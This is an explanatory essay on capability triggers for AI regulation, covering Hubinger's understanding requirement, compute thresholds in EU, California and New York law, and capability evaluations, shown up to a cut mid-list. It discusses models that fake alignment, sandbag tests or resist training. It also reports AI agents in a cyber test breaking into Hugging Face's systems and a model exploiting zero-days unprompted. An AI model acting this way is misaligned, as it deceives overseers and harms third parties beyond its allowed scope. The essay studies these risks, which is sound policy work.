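# Capability triggers for requirements to understand AI models, when capability is hard to measure

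## What is an understanding requirement, and why would capability set it off?

An understanding requirement obliges the developer of an AI model to show, with evidence, why the model behaves as it does, not only how it behaved in tests. The requirement can have tiers, with more capable models placed in higher tiers that demand more of their developers. The capability trigger is the measured condition that moves a model up a tier, such as the amount of computation used to train it or its results on capability tests. If that measurement is wrong, the model is placed under the wrong demands, however well they are written.

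### Understanding a model and testing its behaviour

An ordinary program follows instructions that a programmer wrote. The developers of a large language model instead choose its architecture, data and training method, and training then adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. The developers can read all of these numbers and still not know why the model produces one word rather than another. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that this ignorance is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He borrows a colleague's description of the models as grown more than built.

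A behavioural test does not remove that ignorance. The tester gives the model inputs and grades the outputs, so good results show only that the model did well on the inputs tested. To draw conclusions about untested inputs, the tester has to assume that the model will behave well on them for the same reasons. Suppose a model declines, in every test, to sabotage the code it is working on. It may decline because training gave it no inclination to sabotage, or because it can tell a test from real work. The test outputs are the same in both cases, but the model's behaviour after release might be very different. An explanation of the refusals would distinguish the two cases. It could come from white-box evidence, meaning evidence from a model's internal computations rather than its outputs.

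Interpretability is the field that tries to understand those computations. Researchers have found patterns of activity, called features, that correspond to recognisable concepts, and chains of features, called circuits, that carry out steps of reasoning. For example, when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and a further circuit leads to Austin. This work is far from complete. Anthropic found over 30 million features in a mid-sized model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

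### Hubinger's proposal

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a graduated understanding requirement in 2023, in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*. His central claim, which he repeats in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, is that behavioural tests alone probably cannot establish whether a model is aligned, meaning that it has the aims its developers intended. Catching a capable model that is trying to deceive its testers may be harder than training a model that doesn't deceive. Hubinger worried that governments and companies would define safety as passing behavioural tests, which would leave companies little reason to do the harder work of making sure their models were honest.

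Under his alternative, the examiner would instead judge the developer's understanding, by asking whether the developer can show what sort of model it got and why it got that sort and not another. Behavioural tests would stay, partly because they catch many ordinary failures. They would also measure capability, and the standard for understanding would become stricter as measured capability rose.

Hubinger argued that a workable standard should accept any method that produces understanding, not only interpretability. A developer might instead explain why its training data and rewards would produce an honest model. He favoured this neutrality because the best methods may change a lot over time, and because developers will more readily accept a standard that doesn't prescribe their tools. The standard should also require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, and more of it as capability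 grows. In later comments he added that the guarantee should cover the worst case. An explanation that holds only on average, over a narrow set of inputs, has much the same weakness as a behavioural test.

Nobody knew how to write such a standard, as Hubinger admitted. It was unclear what proof of understanding would even look like, and he could point to no example of anyone understanding a model well enough to rule out the failures he had in mind. He went through the available candidates and found each of them wanting:

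- In causal scrubbing, researchers state which parts of a model matter for a behaviour, scramble the activity of the rest, and check that the behaviour survives. An explanation that calls the whole model relevant passes automatically, because nothing is left to scramble. One repair is to penalise larger explanations.
- In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it. Anthropic has run such a game, and Amodei reports that several teams succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. That is decent evidence about the tools. It does not show that a developer understands the particular model it wants to release, which may have flaws that nobody planted.
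- In a prediction test, the developer forecasts how its model will behave in new situations. But a developer could train a similar model and simply watch what it does, which adds no understanding. The forecasts that matter most also concern situations that testers cannot stage, for example if a model misbehaves only after seeing the solution to a code-breaking problem that the testers cannot solve themselves.

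The objection to prediction tests is perhaps the least decisive of these. Forecasts based on crude statistics about text can only be so accurate, and very accurate forecasts may require real knowledge of the model. A rule could also forbid developers from using one model they don't understand to predict another. But neither answer helps with situations that testers cannot set up.

Hubinger also suggested a weaker version, which would require a developer to explain each failure after it happened. Explaining every past failure would still be a fairly high standard. The weaker version suits a situation where AI improves slowly and failures are recoverable, but it is inadequate once a single failure could be permanent.

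The lack of an agreed method is also the main argument against putting an understanding requirement into law. Amodei wants developers eventually to run something like a brain scan on each model to detect tendencies such as lying or seeking power. But he opposed a legal mandate for such scans at the time, because it wasn't clear what a law should tell companies to do. He preferred requiring them to disclose how they use interpretability before release. His more recent proposals are consistent with this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems improving themselves, and pacing the frontier of AI. None is explicitly an understanding requirement, although he also writes there that keeping control of a model depends in part on how well people can look inside it.

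### Why measure capability by behaviour, but not alignment?

Hubinger's scheme relies on behavioural tests to set the tier but treats them as unreliable for what happens within it, because the tests address different questions. A capability evaluation, as Hubinger defines it, examines whether a model could do a task if it were trying, while an alignment evaluation examines under what circumstances it would try.

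A model that can write working malware might deliberately write broken code when tested. Testers can fine-tune it, which means training it further on that task. Deliberately bad answers then get bad scores, and training adjusts the model's parameters to improve the score. If the model has the ability, enough of this training should bring it out. To keep the ability hidden, the model would have to interfere with its own training, which Hubinger thought would probably take quite advanced skills.

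Training does not correct a model that only pretends to be aligned, because a model with hidden aims that behaves well whenever anyone is watching earns the same score as a model with no hidden aims. Testers can check whether code runs, but they have no independent record of the model's aims to check against. Running more tests of the same kind does not make the pretence harder to keep up.

This explains why capability can be measured from outside. Capability is used as the trigger because if a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, its developer can leave its aims unexplained without much risk. Hubinger thought in 2023 that most models of the time were this weak, but expected this argument for their safety to stop holding as they improved. The developer would then need another reason for confidence, which he argues behavioural tests of alignment cannot provide.

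The asymmetry is a good argument where testers can turn the dangerous capability into a task with gradable answers and actually fine-tune the model on it. It is much weaker elsewhere. Testers who only prompt the model can't rule out sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. Also, some of the capabilities that policymakers care about most are not tasks. For example, Anthropic's current policy includes a threshold very like "doubling the pace of progress across the field of AI", and no one can fine-tune a model on that and grade the result.

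### What Anthropic recommends at each threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework that ties safety measures to capability. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Its central table gives Anthropic's own plans for each of four thresholds, along with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

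| Threshold | What a developer should argue, under the industry recommendations | Support that Anthropic expects the argument to need |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, for people with basic technical training | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe by using the model or stealing it | Safeguards that are hard to circumvent; precautions against opportunistic theft |
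| Substitution for the rare experts whom novel weapons of this kind require | The same, for the stronger groups that could attempt this | Similar measures, strong enough to hold against well-resourced attackers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely | Some combination of internal restrictions and code review, tests showing that models lack the ability, monitoring, and evidence that models "lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users" |
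| Automated research and development, at first in AI itself | No user (even with a state's backing) and no insider gains significant help towards catastrophe, and the models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophe on their own | The measures from the earlier rows to a higher standard, with very high standards of evidence |

The industry column contains no request for interpretability results, other white-box evidence, or an account of a model's reasoning at any of the four thresholds. The closest request is for evidence about propensity, in the third and fourth rows. A developer could offer interpretability findings or only behavioural tests as this evidence, and Anthropic does not say which would be sufficient. So the recommendations share Hubinger's neutrality about methods but omit his demand that the developer understand the model.

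The fourth row still comes close to his reasoning. Anthropic warns there that AI systems may by then be doing much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and may be good at deception, so much of the key evidence could be suspect. Its remedy is to analyze that possibility carefully, but it does not name a type of evidence that would be harder for a model to manipulate.

Interpretability appears in the column for Anthropic's own plans, but only in the fourth row, as part of "systematic alignment assessments". In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals, Anthropic wrote that all its recent system cards (the safety documents it publishes with its models) include evidence from interpretability. The same update retired the alignment goal that covered this work, pending more thought about which goals are useful. That goal, still recorded in Anthropic's *Frontier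 Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to get a signal from interpretability that behavioural methods alone do not give. Anthropic already publishes this evidence, at least for now, but no threshold in the industry column requires it.

Anthropic once seemed to be moving towards a stricter requirement. Amodei expected standardised versions of his brain scan to become a key part of testing models at "AI Safety Level 4", a tier in the company's older scheme. The version of its policy in force until February 2026 required Anthropic to write an affirmative case once a model crossed a threshold for AI research ability. The case had to identify the most pressing misalignment risks and explain how Anthropic had mitigated them. Capability therefore triggered a duty to explain, though the duty concerned risks and mitigations more than the workings of the model. Anthropic then rewrote the policy, arguing mainly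 that one developer cannot make the industry safe by itself.

Parts of a tiered design remain. Once a model crosses the fourth threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers it, although the reviewers assess the report's reasoning and need not examine the model's internals. Anthropic also suggests that adding earlier or more measurable thresholds with lighter demands may be sensible. This is somewhat urgent because the company told investors on November 10, 2026 that it had met the fourth threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

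### A three-tier example, and two ways to get the tier wrong

The standard below is invented to make the effect of measurement errors easier to follow. Neither Hubinger nor Anthropic has proposed its numbers. Its trigger is the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

- Below 10 hours, behavioural tests suffice.
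- From 10 to 100 hours, the developer must explain named dangerous behaviours, such as deceiving users or disabling monitoring, with white-box evidence.
- Above 100 hours, the developer must give a fuller account of how the model works, and outside examiners must be able to test it.

Treating capability as a single scale is a simplification, because Anthropic's thresholds describe quite different abilities. A model that can work on software for days may still be little help to someone making a pathogen.

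A missed trigger occurs when a model stays in a tier too low for its true capability. If a model's true horizon is 16 hours but the testers measure 8, the developer only has to run behavioural tests, and the model goes into use without any explanation of its dangerous behaviours. A false alarm occurs when a model is put in a tier too high, for instance when a model with a true horizon of 8 hours scores 12 because the test tasks happened to resemble its training data.

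Fairly small measurement errors matter. A test that always underestimates horizons by a factor of two leaves every model with a true horizon between 10 and 20 hours in the bottom tier. That range is about 30% of the middle tier on a logarithmic scale (log₁₀ 2), because the middle tier spans a factor of ten. If horizons grow exponentially, the same error delays the trigger by one doubling time.

A missed trigger leaves people relying on a model that could do serious harm, based on tests that cannot show whether it would. That harm may be irreversible. The mistake is also hard to notice, because the model has passed everything its tier requires and nobody has to look further.

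A false alarm wastes money and time. The developer has to explain a model that was too weak to need explaining, interpretability researchers spend months on a harmless system, and users wait for it. Developers do sometimes accept delay for safety. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. But the loss depends heavily on what the higher tier demands. Explaining a few named behaviours might take months. If no existing method can satisfy the top tier, which is a real possibility given Hubinger's admission, a false alarm at 100 hours would keep a safe and useful model off the market until someone invents a method that can.

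The developer bears much of the burden of a false alarm and has good reason to complain about it, while the harm from a missed trigger falls largely on people who don't know that a measurement went wrong. A regulator would therefore probably hear about most of its false alarms, but about very few of its missed triggers until something failed badly.

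## What does a training-compute threshold measure, and which models does it miss?

Laws that sort AI models by capability have mostly relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A training-compute threshold puts a model in a higher tier once its total passes a set number. Because the threshold measures what went into the model, it works as a capability trigger only to the extent that training compute predicts what the model can do.

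### Counting the operations

For many large language models a simple formula gives the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

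For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, so this model falls 10% short. Training it on about 16.7 trillion tokens would reach the threshold, but nobody would expect the extra tokens to make it a different kind of model.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for large dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Using the Commission's example figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (989 trillion operations a second at peak, half of it achieved), training the model above would take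 10,000 chips about three weeks.

The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate within 30%. A developer that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 may therefore have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, and the upper end of that range is above the threshold. This uncertainty matters, but it is small compared with the uncertainty that comes from treating compute as a measure of capability.

The formula can give a much larger error if someone counts every parameter in a model that uses only some of them on each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion on any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 6 × 10^25, six times the EU threshold. Counting only the active ones, which matches the work the chips did, gives 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold.

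### What the EU, California and New York count

The EU's count is cumulative. As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used for fine-tuning and for generating non-public synthetic data (training text written by another model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for safety testing and failed experiments doesn't count.

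California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Most of the law's duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law.

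| | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Above 10^26 operations |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission within two weeks; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | Publish a transparency report for each model; larger developers also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks | Publish safety protocols; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
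| Who can change the number | The Commission, through a delegated act (secondary legislation that it adopts itself) | The Legislature, with yearly advice from the state's Department of Technology | The Legislature |
| Position in December 2026 | Applies, with fines available since August 2 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

None of these duties requires developers to understand their models. A California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 notes that the bill sets no particular standard for what developers disclose. They must explain whether and how they manage risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy, and reports that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The EU goes further by requiring developers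 to test their models and reduce the risks they find, but it doesn't require them to show why a model behaves as it does.

Violations of these duties carry penalties. In California, the maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. In Europe, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission made its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after its new powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

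### The case for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is the most suitable measure available for deciding which models deserve a regulator's attention, mainly because it tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text. In the scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, loss is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times as much compute lowers loss by about 11%. Models with lower loss tend to be better at useful tasks, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue aims of their own.

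That is a chain of three correlations (compute to loss, loss to capability, capability to risk), and Heim and Koessler accept that none of them is perfect. The correlation between loss and capability can be quite rough. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, recounts that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped.

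Regulators can also know a model's training compute before the model exists. Developers plan large training runs in detail because the runs are expensive, so the EU expects them to estimate total compute before they start and to notify the Commission if they expect to exceed the threshold. No capability test can give this much warning. The warning would be especially useful for an understanding requirement, because a developer may need to explain why training produced one sort of model and not another. A developer that knows this in advance can keep intermediate versions of the model and records of its training data, which would be hard to reconstruct later.

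Outsiders can, in principle, check how much compute was used to train a model. A cloud company knows roughly how much computing its customer bought and can confirm a total without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. European practice lags behind this. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter of November 2026 in which three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about compute.

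Heim and Koessler also think compute thresholds are hard to evade. A developer can score badly on a benchmark on purpose and keep the capability, but if it trains a given design with less compute, it gets a weaker model. I think this is true of large reductions in compute but not small ones. Under Kaplan's scaling law, 10% less compute raises the loss by only about half a percent, so a developer whose planned model is slightly over the line can get under it and end up with a model that is barely weaker. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions a related worry among observers, that SB 53's thresholds create a regulatory cliff. But a model cut back to fit under the line is nearly the same as one that was always going to be under it, so the damage is limited if the line was well placed to begin with.

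Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should be a first filter for picking out the models that regulators and developers need to examine. It should generally not decide what safety measures a model finally needs. They argue that requirements should be less burdensome and less definitive when they rest on a cruder proxy for risk, and can be more burdensome when the proxy is better. Compute alone can trigger some precautions, but developers should be able to drop them if later tests show that they were unnecessary.

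### The critics, and what the replies defend

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made a prominent academic case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that thresholds in their current form are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes fast. If governments use thresholds anyway, she would prefer ones that change as the field does, combined with other indicators of risk.

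One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller models from 2024, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, outperform. Falcon has over 20 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but used only about five times as much training compute, because it was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion. The formula gives about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7 × 10^23 for Llama. The example is therefore weaker evidence against compute as a measure of capability than against model size. It's still evidence, because within about a year a model trained with less compute outperformed Falcon.

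California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. He asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and number of computations or on its actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay published soon afterwards, replied that measuring the risks directly would mean running expensive tests on every new model. This might catch some dangerous models that a filter such as a compute threshold would miss, but it would require thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no risk, and small companies would struggle to pay for them. Other proposed filters, such as the number of users, often can't be measured until after release.

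Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what the thresholds are for. They argue that a threshold used as a filter needn't be accurate about each model, and that the laws allow the thresholds to be changed. They also expect any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual.

I find these replies fairly persuasive for existing laws, but they depend on the resulting duties being light. If crossing the threshold only means a notification and some tests, its crudeness doesn't matter much. The replies don't support using compute alone to trigger a demanding duty, and an understanding requirement would be one of the most demanding duties anyone has proposed.

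Hooker's prediction that the thresholds would become outdated has also held up, at least in Europe. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU that had officially crossed 10^25, with several others estimated to have done so. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 worldwide. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to cross it in the following months. Only a few models were above 10^26 in October 2025, according to analysts cited by the Carnegie Endowment, though more have probably crossed it since.

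The EU has been slow to respond. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described French and German pressure to raise the threshold, which would ease the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, was among the experts who supported revising it. The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but in April it still hadn't committed to a change. In September, a public copy of the Act still gave the threshold as 10^25.

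### Efficient algorithms

A compute threshold most often misses a dangerous model because researchers have found better training methods. These methods produce more capability per operation, so a model can be dangerous even though its training compute is below the threshold.

Older estimates in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* imply that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. If that rate held from December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, until December 2026, there would be four doublings. Performance that took 10^25 FLOP at the start would then take about 6 × 10^23, which is a sixteenth of the EU threshold, so the threshold would miss a model trained with that much compute.

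This may be too pessimistic for small models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested the main innovations in small experiments and searched the literature for the rest, but could account for a gain of less than 100 times. Most of the remainder came from improvements whose benefit grows with scale, so they help small models much less. The largest was the switch to the transformer, the design modern language models use. If that pattern continues, efficiency gains will mostly strengthen large models, and fewer of the strengthened models will fall below the threshold.

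However, a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can be more capable than one above that line. DeepSeek-V3 is the clearest case. By DeepSeek's own tests, it beat Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta had released five months earlier, on most benchmarks. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold, and DeepSeek used less than a tenth of that. A trigger at 10^25 would therefore have put Llama in the higher tier and missed DeepSeek-V3, the stronger model. Only part of the compute gap reflects five months of progress, since Meta had deliberately chosen a simpler design.

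Heim and Koessler distinguish efficiency gains from evasion, because a developer who trains more efficiently isn't trying to avoid the rule. The distinction matters for assigning blame, but not for the people relying on the model, who have the same unexplained system either way.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The student can learn from the teacher's worked solutions, so it doesn't have to discover the methods itself. This weakens the argument that a compute threshold is hard to evade, because that argument is based on comparing models that learn in the same way.

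*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares two ways of improving the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct answers to practice problems, brought it to 47% on a hard high-school mathematics competition. Distillation, which here meant fine-tuning the same starting model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by the much larger R1, brought it to about 73%. The starting model had used roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula, so the distilled model was also well under the EU line. Competition mathematics is a narrow test, and the result doesn't show that a distilled model inherits everything the larger model can do, but inheriting the dangerous capabilities would be enough for a capability trigger.

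The EU counts only part of the computing behind a distilled model. A developer must count the computing that a teacher model used to generate non-public training data, but the Commission explicitly excludes the computing that trained the teacher. Suppose a student has 20 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A teacher with 500 billion parameters generates 1 trillion of those tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, which adds 10^24 FLOP. The total is 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of the EU's threshold. It would exclude the teacher's training even if that took 10^26 FLOP.

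The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this problem by also covering any model distilled from a frontier model if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. The cost floor was justified because counting the teacher's compute in full would push every student of a frontier model over the threshold, including small ones that run on a phone and couldn't help anyone do much harm.

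The European Commission can designate a model that falls below the EU's compute threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a panel of scientists alerts it, and it can consider test results, user numbers and access to tools, according to a European Commission question-and-answer page. This is a sensible backstop, but somebody has to notice the model first. Its developer, who knows the most about it, has no duty to report that it is unexpectedly capable.

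### Should the number go up or down?

Efficiency and distillation are both reasons to lower the threshold, but most of the pressure in Europe is to raise it. This is partly because companies dislike regulation and partly because the Act aims at capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission reads this as a target that moves with the frontier, not a fixed level of capability. A threshold with that aim should rise as frontier developers use more compute.

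A trigger for an understanding requirement would instead have to follow an absolute level of capability, because the requirement is meant to ensure that no model able to cause a catastrophe goes unexplained. A model that could help someone build a pathogen in 2025 can still do so after better models appear. It might become less dangerous if society's defences improve, which Heim and Koessler give as one reason a threshold might reasonably go up, but not simply because newer models surpass it. A compute threshold that tracked an absolute level of capability would probably have to fall over time.

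Better algorithms and cheaper chips would already be letting more university groups and start-ups reach any given threshold, and lowering the threshold would bring in still more. Regulators could instead use effective compute, which adjusts the total for algorithmic progress by estimating how much compute an older method would have needed for the same performance. Heim and Koessler advise against this for now. Someone has to choose the test that defines "the same performance", and nobody can know the result before training, so the measure loses most of the advantages of raw compute.

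### False alarms, and what they would cost

A model can also be trained with a great deal of compute without being dangerous. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the EU threshold, so it remains above the threshold even though much better models have followed it. The Commission's guidelines give simpler examples for a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, which is used to identify general-purpose models. A system that can only transcribe speech could use ten times that much training compute, and the Commission would still not treat it as general-purpose.

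A developer whose model reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold can contest the model's classification. It has to notify the Commission and argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, using benchmark results or forecasts along with details of the model's design and training. The burden of proof is on the developer, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The developer can't use safeguards to support its case, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

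Under present law these false alarms are tolerable. The developer runs tests that it might have run anyway, writes a report, and perhaps wins an exemption. Suppose 40 models cross the threshold, only 10 of them are dangerous, and each report takes one person a month. The 30 false alarms then waste 30 person-months of work. If the duty were instead to explain several named behaviours from a model's internal computations, and this took five specialists six months per model, the same false alarms would waste 900 person-months. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much work an understanding requirement would take. But a difference this large is plausible, and the second duty would also occupy scarce researchers who would otherwise be working on the 10 models that need explaining.

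If no current method can satisfy the top tier, developers could waste unlimited effort trying to meet it. By Heim and Koessler's rule, an understanding requirement is far too burdensome and too definitive for a proxy as crude as training compute to trigger.

A right to contest, like the EU's, would reduce this waste. But to use it, a developer would need capability tests to show that its model is weak.

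## How does an evaluation decide that a model has crossed a capability threshold?

An evaluation-based threshold triggers requirements based on the results of tests of what a model can do. A developer needs such tests to show that its large model is harmless, and so does a regulator that suspects a small model is dangerous. In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, AI safety researcher Josh Clymer defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the harm a model will cause in a particular setting. He describes four steps in which testers specify the harm, build a proxy task that resembles it, elicit the model's best performance on that task, and extrapolate from that performance to the real risk.

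### Testing for autonomous cyberattack

OpenAI went through this process publicly in the summer of 2026 with Astra, a model then still in development. The capability was attacking computer systems without human help.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, by specific harms. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Careful testers could disagree about whether five systems are "many", or whether a particular company's network is "hardened". Summaries can also loosen the definition. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) prints the full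 text, but its opening summary omits "all severity levels" and replaces "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", so more models would meet the summary's version.

Testers can't let a model attack a real power grid, so they need a proxy. OpenAI used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working exploits for known vulnerabilities. Astra scored 100%, but its training data may have contained exploits for those vulnerabilities (a problem called contamination), so it could have remembered them. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model.

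Exploiting a flaw that somebody else has found is also only part of the feared attack, which includes finding the flaw. Astra provided some evidence that it can do this when it discovered and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) during the test, unprompted. But realistic proxies can also be risky. In an earlier incident, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

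Elicitation has to account for two reasons a model could perform better in real use than in testing. First, someone may work hard to misuse it. The testers' red team represents that person, so it needs at least as much skill and labour. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably more capable than the lone terrorists it represents. It would be far less capable than a state's hacking unit, or than everyone who might experiment with a model whose weights are public combined. Second, a model that was sandbagging during the test may do better in use.

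Testers can prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. This makes a large difference for a model like Astra, which refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). Testing an ordinary public version and counting refusals as failures would mostly measure the safeguards. OpenAI's published scores come from a configuration with the fuller access it gives to people defending computer systems.

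Testers can also fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. Hubinger expected this to bring out a hidden ability unless the model interfered with its own training. Clymer worries that fine-tuning could also fail for more ordinary reasons. It often teaches a model to imitate human demonstrations, but the model might do better with methods that no human would choose. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, and a model trained to copy the humans could lose that advantage. Testers may also have too few examples for the training to work.

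Reinforcement learning avoids some of this by letting the model find its own methods. It works fairly well for hacking, because a program can check whether an exploit worked, but much less well for tasks such as persuasion, because human graders may not recognise a good performance.

The last step is to extrapolate from the test results. Experts working for OpenAI had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Once the browser opened a file, Astra's exploits escaped the sandbox (the barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer) and ran commands on the machine. In the operating system, Astra started with an ordinary user's account and gained full control. On September 1, OpenAI concluded from these attacks and the benchmark results that Astra met the Critical threshold.

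That is a reasonable inference, because browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software. But a handful of targets is a small sample of "many" critical systems, and OpenAI did not say how many would have been enough. Extrapolation can also overstate the danger. A bank's security staff might notice and stop an attack, which a test without active defenders would not show.

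### Ruling a capability in, and ruling it out

OpenAI had reached a weaker conclusion more than three weeks earlier. After a few days of internal tests and expert assessment, it announced on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra.

Testers can show that a model has a capability with one convincing demonstration, as long as they exclude contamination and hidden human help. If Astra has escaped the browser's sandbox, it can escape, even if its earlier attempts failed. To show that a model lacks the capability, testers have to show that no prompt, tool or further training available to an attacker would have produced a success. A failed test supports this only to the extent that a capable model would have passed it.

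Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has some capability, and that a model without it never passes their test. If their elicitation would bring out the capability nine times in ten, a failed test lowers the probability to about 9% (0.05 / 0.55). If it would work only half the time, the probability is still 33% after a failure. In both cases a pass proves that the model has the capability, so weak elicitation makes a pass less likely but no less conclusive. It does make a failure much weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability.

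Small tests can also miss a capability. A model that can break into 5% of hardened targets has a 36% chance of failing on all 20 test targets (0.95²⁰), even if the elicitation is perfect. An attacker who used the same model against 1,000 such targets could expect to break into about 50.

There are cheaper ways to rule a capability out than measuring a model's best performance on a whole attack. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of practice among the large AI developers, describes three common types of assessment:

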